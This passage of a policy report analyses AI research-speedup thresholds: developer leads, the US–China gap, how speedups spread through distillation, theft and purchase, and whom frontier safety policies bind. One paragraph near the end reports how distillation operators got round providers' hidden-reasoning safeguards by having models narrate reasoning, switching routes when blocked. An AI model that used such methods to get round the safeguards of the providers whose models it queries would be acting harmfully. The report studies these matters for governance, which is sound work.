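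Only the last option removes the advantage of not reporting, because a developer below 2x has a reason to prove it and one above 2x gains nothing by hiding it. However, a single covered company would then trigger the any-developer rule by failing to report, even if it was small and slow. A regulator could reduce these false alarms by setting a deadline and accepting an outside estimate in place of a report.

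Epoch AI's index leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark results, but Epoch also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, so a company can't keep a released model off the index just by publishing little. The same approach could supply a fallback estimate for a developer that sends no report. It would not cover unreleased models unless the developer let an assessor test them, so a regulator could keep the 2x assumption until the developer allowed this.

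## How far ahead is the leading developer, and what does a speedup do to its lead?

In mid-2026 the top four US developers were within about four months of one another on Epoch AI's index, and by most estimates China was about six months behind them. The choice of rule matters less when leads are this short, because followers soon reach the level at which the leader crossed a threshold. But if one developer doubles its pace and the others do not, its lead grows each year by a year's worth of progress at the old pace.

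### Leads among US developers

The table ranks four US developers by the Epoch AI score of the best model each had released by May 2026. The last column converts the score gaps into months at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best model | ECI (90% interval) | Behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 (155.8–167.5) | – |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 (154.4–164.9) | 2.3 months |
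| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 (153.1–164.1) | 2.7 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 (151.5–163.7) | 3.6 months |

Every interval is more than 10 points wide, or about nine months of progress, so the true order may be different. Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results arrive, which is why GPT-5.5 Pro has 159.4 here and 161.7 in the September figures given earlier.

### The US, China and open-weight models

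Estimates of how far China trails the US depend partly on how the gap is defined. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capabilities. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capabilities. Most published estimates are of the backward-looking gap, because estimating the forward-looking gap requires a forecast.

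People disagreed most about Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied largely on rankings by Arena, which has people vote for the output they prefer. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up. In April, before Kimi K3, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index had found the gap largely closed.

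scaling01 shows how much the choice of test matters. Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index but about five months behind on ECI. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and it ignores differences in difficulty between benchmarks. ECI is the better guide to general ability, though scaling01 had to calculate Kimi K3's score from the first few results. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, reached a similar figure by judgement.

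The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, some on private benchmarks. It puts the results on a common scale, much as ECI does, to find which US model a Chinese model matches. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

Two broader estimates come from *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and from *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, by the New York Times reporters Volz and Metz (2026).

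| Source | Date | Basis | US lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | ECI, looking back | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own tests | About 6 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis, looking back | 1.2–1.6 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on ECI, looking back | 4.4–5.3 months |
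| scaling01 | July 2026 | ECI, looking forward to Claude Mythos Preview's level | 8.6–8.8 months |
| Mowshowitz | July 2026 | Judgement of Kimi K3 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Judgement | 4–8 months |
| Volz and Metz | September 2026 | Usual estimate among Western experts | Around 6 months |

The gap may be widening again. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, with export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures. (Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.)

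*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), from Epoch AI, compares the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models on ECI. Between January and May 2026, the open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, up from three in Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis. The best open-weight models in the 2026 period were Chinese, so this is largely the same gap measured another way.

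The same comparison gives an average gap of 8 points, which would be almost seven months at 14 points a year. The frontier moves in jumps, so a lead in points converts only roughly into months. A rule that depends on the size of a lead would need to specify the unit and the method.

### Which developer is the leader?

The record can change hands quickly. According to Epoch AI's May figures, OpenAI held it on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3 Codex, Google DeepMind took it on 19 February with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI took it back on 5 March with GPT-5.4 Pro. A rule based on the leading developer would have depended on Google DeepMind's pace for those two weeks.

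New data can also change the estimate of who was leading at an earlier date. Epoch AI's figures from the end of 2025 put Google DeepMind ahead, with Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 152.0. By May 2026, Epoch AI had revised those scores to 153.5 and 153.7, which put OpenAI ahead. According to the later figures, a regulator that applied the leading-developer rule in December 2025 would have examined the wrong company.

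The leading model also depends on the test. In CAISI's July report, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored highest on five of the nine benchmarks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the other four. Mythos Preview was well ahead at turning software flaws into working attacks (57% against 41%), but several of the other differences were within the margin of error. GLM-5.2 beat Mythos Preview on one mathematics test, where all the models scored at least 95%.

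Kimi K3's results are even more uneven. It ranked first for front-end coding, ahead of Claude Fable 5, but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems on the FrontierMath benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. In a joint test by the British and US government institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest US models averaged 28.5.

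The skills most relevant to a threshold on AI research are those that researchers use. One is writing low-level code that makes experiments run faster on AI chips, and scaling01 found Kimi K3 at the frontier of this skill alongside Fable 5. A developer could therefore be well behind the leader on a general index but close to it in the ability to speed up its own research.

Unreleased models make public rankings less reliable. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but its employees had been using a version since 24 February. scaling01 estimates the model's ECI score at 161. In late February, Google DeepMind's best released model scored 156.6, OpenAI's 155.9 and Anthropic's 155.3. These public scores put Anthropic third, though it may have been almost four months ahead of the public record. We still can't tell who was leading, because the February version may have been weaker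 than the one announced and Anthropic's rivals may have had unreleased models too.

A regulator could avoid naming a single leader by covering every developer within, say, six months of the record. On the May figures, all four US developers would qualify, so the leading-developer rule would work as an any-developer rule for those four.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Let G be the starting gap, measured in months of progress at the baseline pace. If the leader moves at s_L times that pace and the follower at s_F times, the gap after t months is

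D = G + (s_L − s_F)t

The follower then needs D / s_F months to reach the leader's present level. Both speeds must be expressed as multiples of the same baseline, because a developer that doubles a slow pace may still be slower than its rival.

The table starts from a three-month gap and shows the position a year later. Its last two columns give the forward-looking and backward-looking gaps.

| Leader | Follower | Gap in baseline progress | Time for the follower to reach the leader's present level | Time since the leader was at the follower's level |
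|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1x | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 2x | 1x | 15 months | 15 months | 7.5 months |
| 2x | 1.5x | 9 months | 6 months | 4.5 months |
| 2x | 2x | 3 months | 1.5 months | 1.5 months |

When only the leader speeds up, the backward-looking gap understates how far behind the follower is. The follower is 15 months from reaching the leader's current level, but the leader was at the follower's level only seven and a half months ago. The backward-looking gap also reacts late. It stays at three months for the first three months after the leader doubles its pace, because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before speeding up. A government watching the usual published estimates would see no change during that time.

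When both developers speed up, the leader's lead in calendar time shrinks even though the difference between their models stays the same. In the bottom row, the lead falls from three months to six weeks. Mowshowitz makes this point about Kimi K3, which was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now".

### Why copying shortens the gap

The analysis so far leaves out the leader's effect on the follower's pace. Followers learn from the leader's models and methods, and they avoid some dead ends because the leader has already shown what works. They have more to copy when the gap is larger.

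The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by 4 to 8 months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling US models and using algorithms discovered in the US. If the lead is six months, China would take about a year to make six months' progress, so its average pace would be about half what it is now.

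A simple model can turn this into a forecast. Suppose the follower's pace is

s_F = a + kD

where a is the pace it could manage alone and k is the extra pace that copying provides for each month of gap. If a six-month gap has been steady with both sides at 1x, and closing it would take a year once the leader stopped, then a is about 0.20 and k about 0.13.

If the leader doubles its pace, the gap grows from 6 months to 12 over the next year, then levels off at about 13.5 months. If the follower had stayed at 1x, the gap would have reached 18 months after a year and kept growing. Copying limits the lead in this model, but the leader still ends up more than twice as far ahead as before.

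The limit depends on how open the leader is. If the leader began withholding its best models and methods when it sped up, and this halved k, the gap would level off at about 27 months. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions for China, since they rest on one group's rough estimates and assume that copying grows linearly with the gap.

### What the size of the lead does to each rule

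An invented example shows how a lead affects when each rule is triggered. Five developers start at 1x, and each one's multiple rises by 0.1 a month once its speedup begins. The leader's speedup begins before the other four developers' and reaches 2x in month 10, which triggers the any-developer and leading-developer rules.

| Followers' delay | Mean reaches 2x | Median reaches 2x | Leader's progress between month 10 and the mean reaching 2x |
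|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Month 12.4 | Month 13 | 5 months' worth |
| 12 months | Month 19.6 | Month 22 | 24 months' worth |
| They never speed up | Month 50 | Never | 160 months' worth |

With a three-month delay, the choice between these rules hardly matters, because the any-developer rule is met only about ten weeks before the mean rule, and measuring the speedup could easily take longer than that. With a twelve-month delay, the leader makes two years' worth of progress before the mean reaches the threshold. If the followers never speed up, the leader has to reach 6x before the mean reaches 2x.

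In case (a), with one developer at 4.0x and four at 1.2x, the fast developer's lead grows, but an average never shows it. If that developer starts three months ahead, measured in progress at 1x speed, it is 36.6 months ahead after a year. The others, at 1.2x, would then need two and a half years to reach the level it had at that point.

### Could one developer's lead run away?

The argument for a runaway lead is that a developer can use its best model to build a better one before anyone else has access to either, and that rivals get less warning if the speedup comes from software alone.

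Even a lead that stays constant in calendar time becomes more important as progress speeds up. At 4x speed, a three-month lead is worth a full year of progress at the 1x rate. In one worked example, the AI Futures Project assumes that getting from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at almost every cognitive task takes 18 months. A follower six months behind would still have a third of that period to go when the leader finished.

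scaling01's trend lines offer some support for a lasting US lead, since on ECI the Chinese line never catches the American one. scaling01 also thinks public scores understate the lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be holding back stronger models while the legal position on releases was uncertain. But the same method applied to the Artificial Analysis index has China overtaking the US in late 2027, so the forecast depends heavily on the choice of test.

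Theft could end a lead abruptly. The AI Futures Project notes that US companies are far from able to protect their models against a hostile state, so China might obtain superhuman AI soon after a US company built it. The project thinks the US could gain a larger lead by slowing down while it improved security. The limited supply of compute for experiments also weakens the feedback from a research speedup.

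Recent history offers little evidence that a speedup lets one developer pull far ahead. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, about a year before Anthropic's did. Without copying, that would have added about 12 months of baseline progress to OpenAI's lead, but Anthropic had caught up by mid-2026. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's speedup came from reasoning models and did not compound the way a speedup from automated research might.

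The gap between released US and Chinese models follows a similar pattern. The best US model was almost 9 points ahead of the best Chinese one on Epoch AI's figures from the end of 2025, and Fable 5 was only about 4.5 points ahead of Kimi K3 on scaling01's figures in July. In September, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, called the gap "narrow and fragile" in Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The gap could be wider if unreleased models were counted.

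Among US developers, the best evidence for a growing lead is Anthropic's recent pace. scaling01 estimates that Anthropic gains 25 ECI points a year and OpenAI 14.3. If the two started level and kept to those rates, OpenAI would be nine months behind after a year. But without Mythos Preview, Anthropic's rate falls to 18.1 points a year, and OpenAI would be only about three months behind.

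## How fast does a research speedup spread to other developers?

In the best-documented cases, other teams reproduced a new AI method within three to seven months of its release. A research speedup seems to take longer to spread. The delay depends heavily on whether the developer that speeds up first sells its best models or keeps them for its own research.

### Discoveries and tools

When a developer's research speeds up, other developers might want both its discoveries, such as a better way to train models, and the AI system that helps its researchers make discoveries faster. A developer that copies a discovery improves its next model, while one that obtains the AI system can speed up all of its later research.

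A developer that copies a leader's advances can look the same in the data as one whose own research has sped up. Suppose a leader goes from gaining 15 points a year on a capability index to gaining 30, and a follower that used to gain 15 reproduces each of the leader's advances six months later. After that delay, the follower also gains 30 points a year. Its measured speedup is 2x, although its own researchers work no faster than before. If the leader stopped, the follower would run out of advances to copy within six months and fall back to the pace it could manage alone.

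A rule that requires three developers to reach 2x could therefore be triggered when only one of them has automated much of its research. Anthropic's threshold requires AI automation to be a plausible cause of the doubling, but a follower would have to decide whether another company's automation counts.

### Publication, imitation and staff moves

Reasoning models are the clearest recent example of a method spreading between developers. OpenAI previewed the first one, o1, in September 2024 and published little about how it worked. Three rivals released their own three to five months later: Google in December, DeepSeek (R1) in January 2025 and Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) in February.

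Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that the delay was short partly because a company will put far more effort into reproducing a method once it knows the method works. DeepSeek may also have needed only about a tenth of the training compute that OpenAI used for o1, though the o1 figure is a guess.

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took a little longer to copy. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. Epoch AI points out that even a developer that immediately understood a rival's method would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and would usually have to run many experiments first.

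OpenAI's speedup spread more slowly than its method. Anthropic had a reasoning model within five months of OpenAI's release, but its pace of progress doubled about a year after OpenAI's did. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both speedups, as nostalgebraist suspects, Anthropic had the basic technique for months before it got the full benefit. These delays are counted from the release date, so they leave out any time OpenAI spent using the method in private.

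Researchers who change jobs can take unpublished knowledge with them. It is hard to tell how long this knowledge takes to spread, because companies rarely announce what a new employee has taught them. Researchers also move in both directions, and the companies with the most compute can offer higher pay. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there.

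A departing researcher's knowledge also goes out of date sooner when research is faster. If the old employer's research is moving at twice its earlier pace, someone who spends six months between jobs arrives missing as much progress as the employer used to make in a year.

### Buying the tool

Rivals can buy many of the AI systems that speed up research. Fortune (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens (the pieces of text a model produces), compared with $15 for Kimi K3. A researcher who used a million of Fable 5's output tokens every working day would cost an employer about $12,500 a year, plus a charge for input. The $12,500 is under 4% of a junior researcher's salary at OpenAI or Anthropic.

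Contracts are formally a bigger obstacle than price. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, notes that OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Anthropic similarly restricts training competing systems without permission. Such terms would be difficult to enforce when the work is ordinary programming, because an engineer fixing a rival's training code could look much like any other user. Anthropic's study of its coding tool covered about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people.

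The developer that makes the best tool can use it before other developers can buy it. Anthropic had a head start of more than six weeks with Mythos Preview, which did not go on general sale even when the company announced it. If every developer could buy the best tool on the day its maker's staff began using it, several might reach a 2x speedup within weeks of one another.

That head start can matter a great deal. Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, while Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is a single task, and research as a whole did not become 52 times as fast, but rivals could not buy Mythos Preview.

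Governments can close this channel too. In mid-2026 the US government temporarily imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable and told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at first, according to Fortune (2026).

A developer that nobody will sell to can still download an open-weight model, though it will be a few months behind the best closed ones. Prominent US developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026).

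### Distillation

Distillation can begin almost as soon as a model goes on sale. In November 2024, two months after the o1 preview, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, and trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because it got repeated use out of one expensive query.

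Distilling a model doesn't take much data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But a much smaller model loses a good deal of the original's ability. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

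American complaints about the practice grew during 2026. In February, as Just Security recounts, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory that named those three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai.

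The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that, according to the advisory, Moonshot drew on 18 US models for Kimi K2 and K3, including Fable 5. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that DeepSeek's campaigns began in late 2024 and that by mid-2026 Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from models that included GPT-5.5. The Pro version of GPT-5.5 had come out only in April. The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, a weaker claim than saying it directed them.

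China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations the next day. Its spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Chinese officials had made a similar defence to the US Commerce Department at talks in Chengdu in July, where they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. The US agencies accept that distillation is common, but object to the scale of the companies' distillation and to how they got round restrictions.

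### How much of the catching up does distillation explain?

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Some independent writers also think people overstate its importance. Beren (2026) calls it "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress and doubts that ending it would do massive harm. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, expects that losing access to US models would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent companies more than large ones with plenty of their own data.

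The AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives a technical reason for doubt in *How distillation is used today*. In distillation, a developer uses a stronger model's answers mainly to give its own model a starting point, especially in an unfamiliar subject. Long and difficult work follows, much of it reinforcement learning. As that later work has grown, distillation accounts for less of the final performance. The strongest model's answers also aren't always the best ones to train on.

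Lambert and the US agencies also disagree about Kimi K3. The agencies list Fable 5 among the models Moonshot used for it, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect. Fable 5 was released in June and Kimi K3 in July, which left too little time for a full training run. Moonshot could still have used some of Fable 5's answers late in training, so both accounts may be partly right.

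Epoch AI's estimate allows a rough calculation of what is at stake. It thinks distillation might let a developer match a broad range of frontier abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Take "several" to mean three to five, and suppose effective compute grows 35-fold a year, as Anthropic estimated in 2025. The saving is then worth

12 × ln 3 / ln 35 ≈ 3.7 months

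at the low end and 5.4 months at the high end. Without distillation, a company six months behind might have been ten or eleven months behind. That would be a large part of its catching up, even if most of its progress came from its own work.

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted, which implies a bigger effect. But the estimate also counts algorithms that Chinese companies learn from the US, and cutting off access to American models would not stop those algorithms from spreading.

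### Theft

Stealing a model's weights could be the fastest way for a speedup to spread, because the thief needs no training run, only enough chips to run the model. Stolen methods would take longer to help, since the thief would still have to train a model with them. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

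A speedup could also spread through theft. Competitors can't distill a model that its developer never sells or releases, but a spy or hacker might still copy it.

### What slows the spread

If a developer keeps a model for internal use, other developers can't buy access to it or distill it. The AI Futures Project has suggested that companies be allowed to use a model for AI research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a model before its developer could use it to speed up research.

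A follower with less compute can do less with the same tool. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A company with more chips can run more copies of an AI researcher and test more of their ideas. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling overall progress takes a 7.4x researcher uplift. A follower with an identical model that could run only enough AI for a 3.52x uplift would stay at 1.5x overall progress, below a 2x threshold.

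Export controls add to this for Chinese companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told *Scientific American* that Chinese developers "talk about it all the time" ("China's open AI strategy is changing the race"). In November the US government announced further restrictions on chip sales.

Security measures have had mixed results. US developers hide much of their models' reasoning, which makes the answers harder to learn from. According to The Next Web, the advisory describes prompts that get around this by asking a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer. When a provider blocked one route, the operators' systems switched automatically to another. The agencies suggest that providers quietly alter the output they give to suspected distillers, but customers wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing why.

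Secrecy slows the spread of discoveries in particular, and Anthropic gave this as its reason for redacting METR's November assessment. If Anthropic is right, publishing the full assessment would have shortened its rivals' delay. METR found it difficult even to describe some of the redactions without revealing the information. Outsiders would therefore need some of the same evidence to check a speedup that rivals would need to copy it.

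These obstacles make the delay hard to forecast. Fortune reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model close to the best American ones, appeared six months before many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected such a model.

### How long a majority rule would wait

Suppose one of five developers reaches 2x today and the others follow after 3, 6, 9 and 15 months. Each developer goes straight from 1x to 2x and stays there.

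| Developers that must reach 2x | Rule fires | Leader's progress by then, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| One (any-developer rule) | Now | None |
| Two | Month 3 | 6 months' worth |
| Three (majority) | Month 6 | 12 months' worth |
| Four | Month 9 | 18 months' worth |
| All five | Month 15 | 30 months' worth |

A majority rule triggers six months after the any-developer rule, and a rule based on the mean triggers later still. The mean is only 1.6x in month 6, and because no developer exceeds 2x in this example, the mean reaches 2x only when the last developer does.

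Whether six months matters depends on how far off the danger is and how long the response takes. Suppose the leader is 24 months of ordinary progress away from a dangerous capability when it first reaches 2x. It will get there in 12 months at 2x, or in 6 months if it speeds up further and averages 4x. Suppose also that confirming the leader has crossed the threshold takes two and a half months, about as long as METR spent at Anthropic. The preparation times below are invented.

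| Response | Time to prepare | Ready under the any-developer rule | Ready under a majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reports to a regulator | 1 month | Month 3.5 | Month 9.5 |
| Inspectors inside the company | 3 months | Month 5.5 | Month 11.5 |
| Security against state hackers | 9 months | Month 11.5 | Month 17.5 |
| A new law | 24 months | Month 26.5 | Month 32.5 |

If the leader stays at 2x, the majority rule's delay is harmless for reports and inspectors, which are ready before month 12 under either rule. The delay might also help, since two more crossings make it less likely that the first was a measurement error. But better security is ready in time only under the any-developer rule. If the leader averages 4x, the majority rule is too late for every response in the table, while the any-developer rule still leaves time for reports and inspectors. A new law comes too late in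 all these cases, so a legislature would have to pass it before any developer crossed the threshold.

A majority rule also gives the leader a reason for secrecy, because the rule takes effect later if rivals take longer to catch up. If keeping its best model private doubled every follower's delay, the third developer would not reach a 2x speedup until month 12. By then, even a leader that had stayed at 2x would have the dangerous capability.

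## Who should be bound when one developer crosses first?

A threshold has a trigger and duties that follow from it, and those duties can fall on companies that did not set off the trigger. In March 2019, after Boeing 737 MAX crashes at two airlines, regulators grounded the plane at every airline that flew it. Similarly, a research speedup at one AI developer could create duties for that developer alone or for its rivals too.

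### Four combinations

| What fires the threshold | Who has duties | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer's pace | That developer | The burden falls where the speedup is | Rivals may overtake it |
| One developer's pace | All frontier developers | No rival gains by carrying on | Slower developers pay for another's speedup |
| The frontier's pace | All frontier developers | Everyone is treated alike | An average can miss one company racing ahead |
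| The frontier's pace | Only the fastest | Most companies carry on as before | Rivals almost as fast stay free |

Companies' own policies mostly bind whichever company crosses the threshold. Anthropic's 2025 wording created an odd fifth combination, in which the best model from any developer could trigger the threshold but only Anthropic had to act.

Recent proposals from OpenAI lean towards duties that apply to all developers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wants limits for the whole industry, with perplexity as the shared metric. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* offered a starting point for shared safety standards. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier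 reinforcement-learning run. That duty would apply to any developer continuing such a run, so nobody would have to decide who crossed the threshold first.

Binding only the fastest developer after a frontier-wide trigger is the hardest combination to defend. Suppose five developers have speedups of 2.3x, 2.2x, 2.2x, 2.1x and 2.1x. Slowing the one at 2.3x leaves the other four above 2x, and the difference between 2.3x and 2.2x is far smaller than the error in measuring either.

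### Would rivals overtake the developer that slows down?

Anthropic made the main argument against binding one developer alone when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It argued that the overall risk depends on what every developer does. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic thought this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated the plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone.

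How much force this has depends on how far the duty slows the developer. Suppose the leader is G months ahead, measured in progress at the baseline pace. If the duty holds it to d times that pace while its followers move at f times, they draw level after

G / (f − d) months

as long as f is larger than d. With a three-month lead, this gives:

| Leader's pace under the duty | Followers at 1x | Followers at 1.5x | Followers at 2x |
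|---|---|---|---|
| 2x (reports and inspections only) | Never | Never | Never |
| 1x | Never | 6 months | 3 months |
| 0.5x | 6 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| Complete halt | 3 months | 2 months | 1.5 months |

Reports and inspections barely slow anyone, so the objection hardly applies to them. Even a duty that returns the leader to its old pace doesn't shrink its lead while its rivals are still at 1x. But some safeguards may require a long halt. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, saw no plausible way to protect models against state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something with a similar effect (Karnofsky, 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Rivals would close a three-month lead during a pause that long, though they might take longer than the table suggests because they would have less to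 copy while the leader stood still.

When one developer overtakes another, the danger grows only if the new leader is less careful than the old one. Anthropic's argument depends on this being true. Any company can believe that its rivals are less careful, which gives all of them a convenient reason to keep going.

OpenAI slowed down alone in the summer of 2026, after a security incident involving Hugging Face and early signs that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. At the frontier's recent pace, two weeks of progress is about half an ECI point, too little to change any developer's ranking. The episode shows that a company will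 accept a short delay without any promise from its rivals, but it is poor evidence about whether a company would accept a delay of nine months.

Karnofsky thinks a pause by one developer might help raise the alarm in some circumstances, but he expects that a developer will be unable to show that its models are safe long before it can show that they are dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stronger protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped work on evidence like that might appear to be raising a false alarm.

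Binding only the company that crosses the threshold also gives it a reason to avoid concluding that it has crossed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, lists this among Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher level could have meant very costly safeguards or a pause. In August, one of Anthropic's indicators came out at 1.97x against a threshold of 2x. When an estimate is that close, a small choice of method determines whether the company is bound.

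### Anthropic's commitments that depend on its rivals

An appendix to Anthropic's policy sets out commitments for three situations. Two of these situations depend on "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's AI research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it commits to | Will it delay its own work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Requiring a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
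| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has, or will soon have, such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Matching or exceeding those competitors' overall reduction in risk | Yes, for as long as it falls short of them |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

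Anthropic calls these commitments high-level and limited, and expects that it often won't know enough to tell which situation it is in. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments don't cover.

The largest gap lies between the first two rows. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and two rivals are about to have one. One rival has excellent safeguards and the other has poor ones. Anthropic hasn't committed to delay in this case, because it isn't clearly in the lead and its competitors don't all have strong safety measures. It would only have to try to copy any improvements that are easy to adopt. A single careless rival therefore frees Anthropic from waiting, even though Anthropic rewrote the policy out of concern that careless developers would set the pace.

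This could easily be the usual situation. With the leading US developers only months apart, Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that nobody else was close. Even when it did, the commitment would lapse as the lead shrank. If Anthropic were six months ahead and considered a lead of more than two months significant (the policy sets no figure), a complete halt would last at most four months if rivals kept progressing at 1x speed.

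A separate part of the policy covers marginal risk, the risk one developer adds given the risk that others already impose. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own are creating high risk across the industry but still goes ahead, partly because its own contribution is relatively small, its risk report must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, what good it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk played a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it by themselves.

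Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk rivals already pose. The public would then at least learn that the company thought the situation was dangerous and was continuing anyway.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

OpenAI's framework allows for weaker safeguards if a rival develops or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It can then adjust its own requirements only if it

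- judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim

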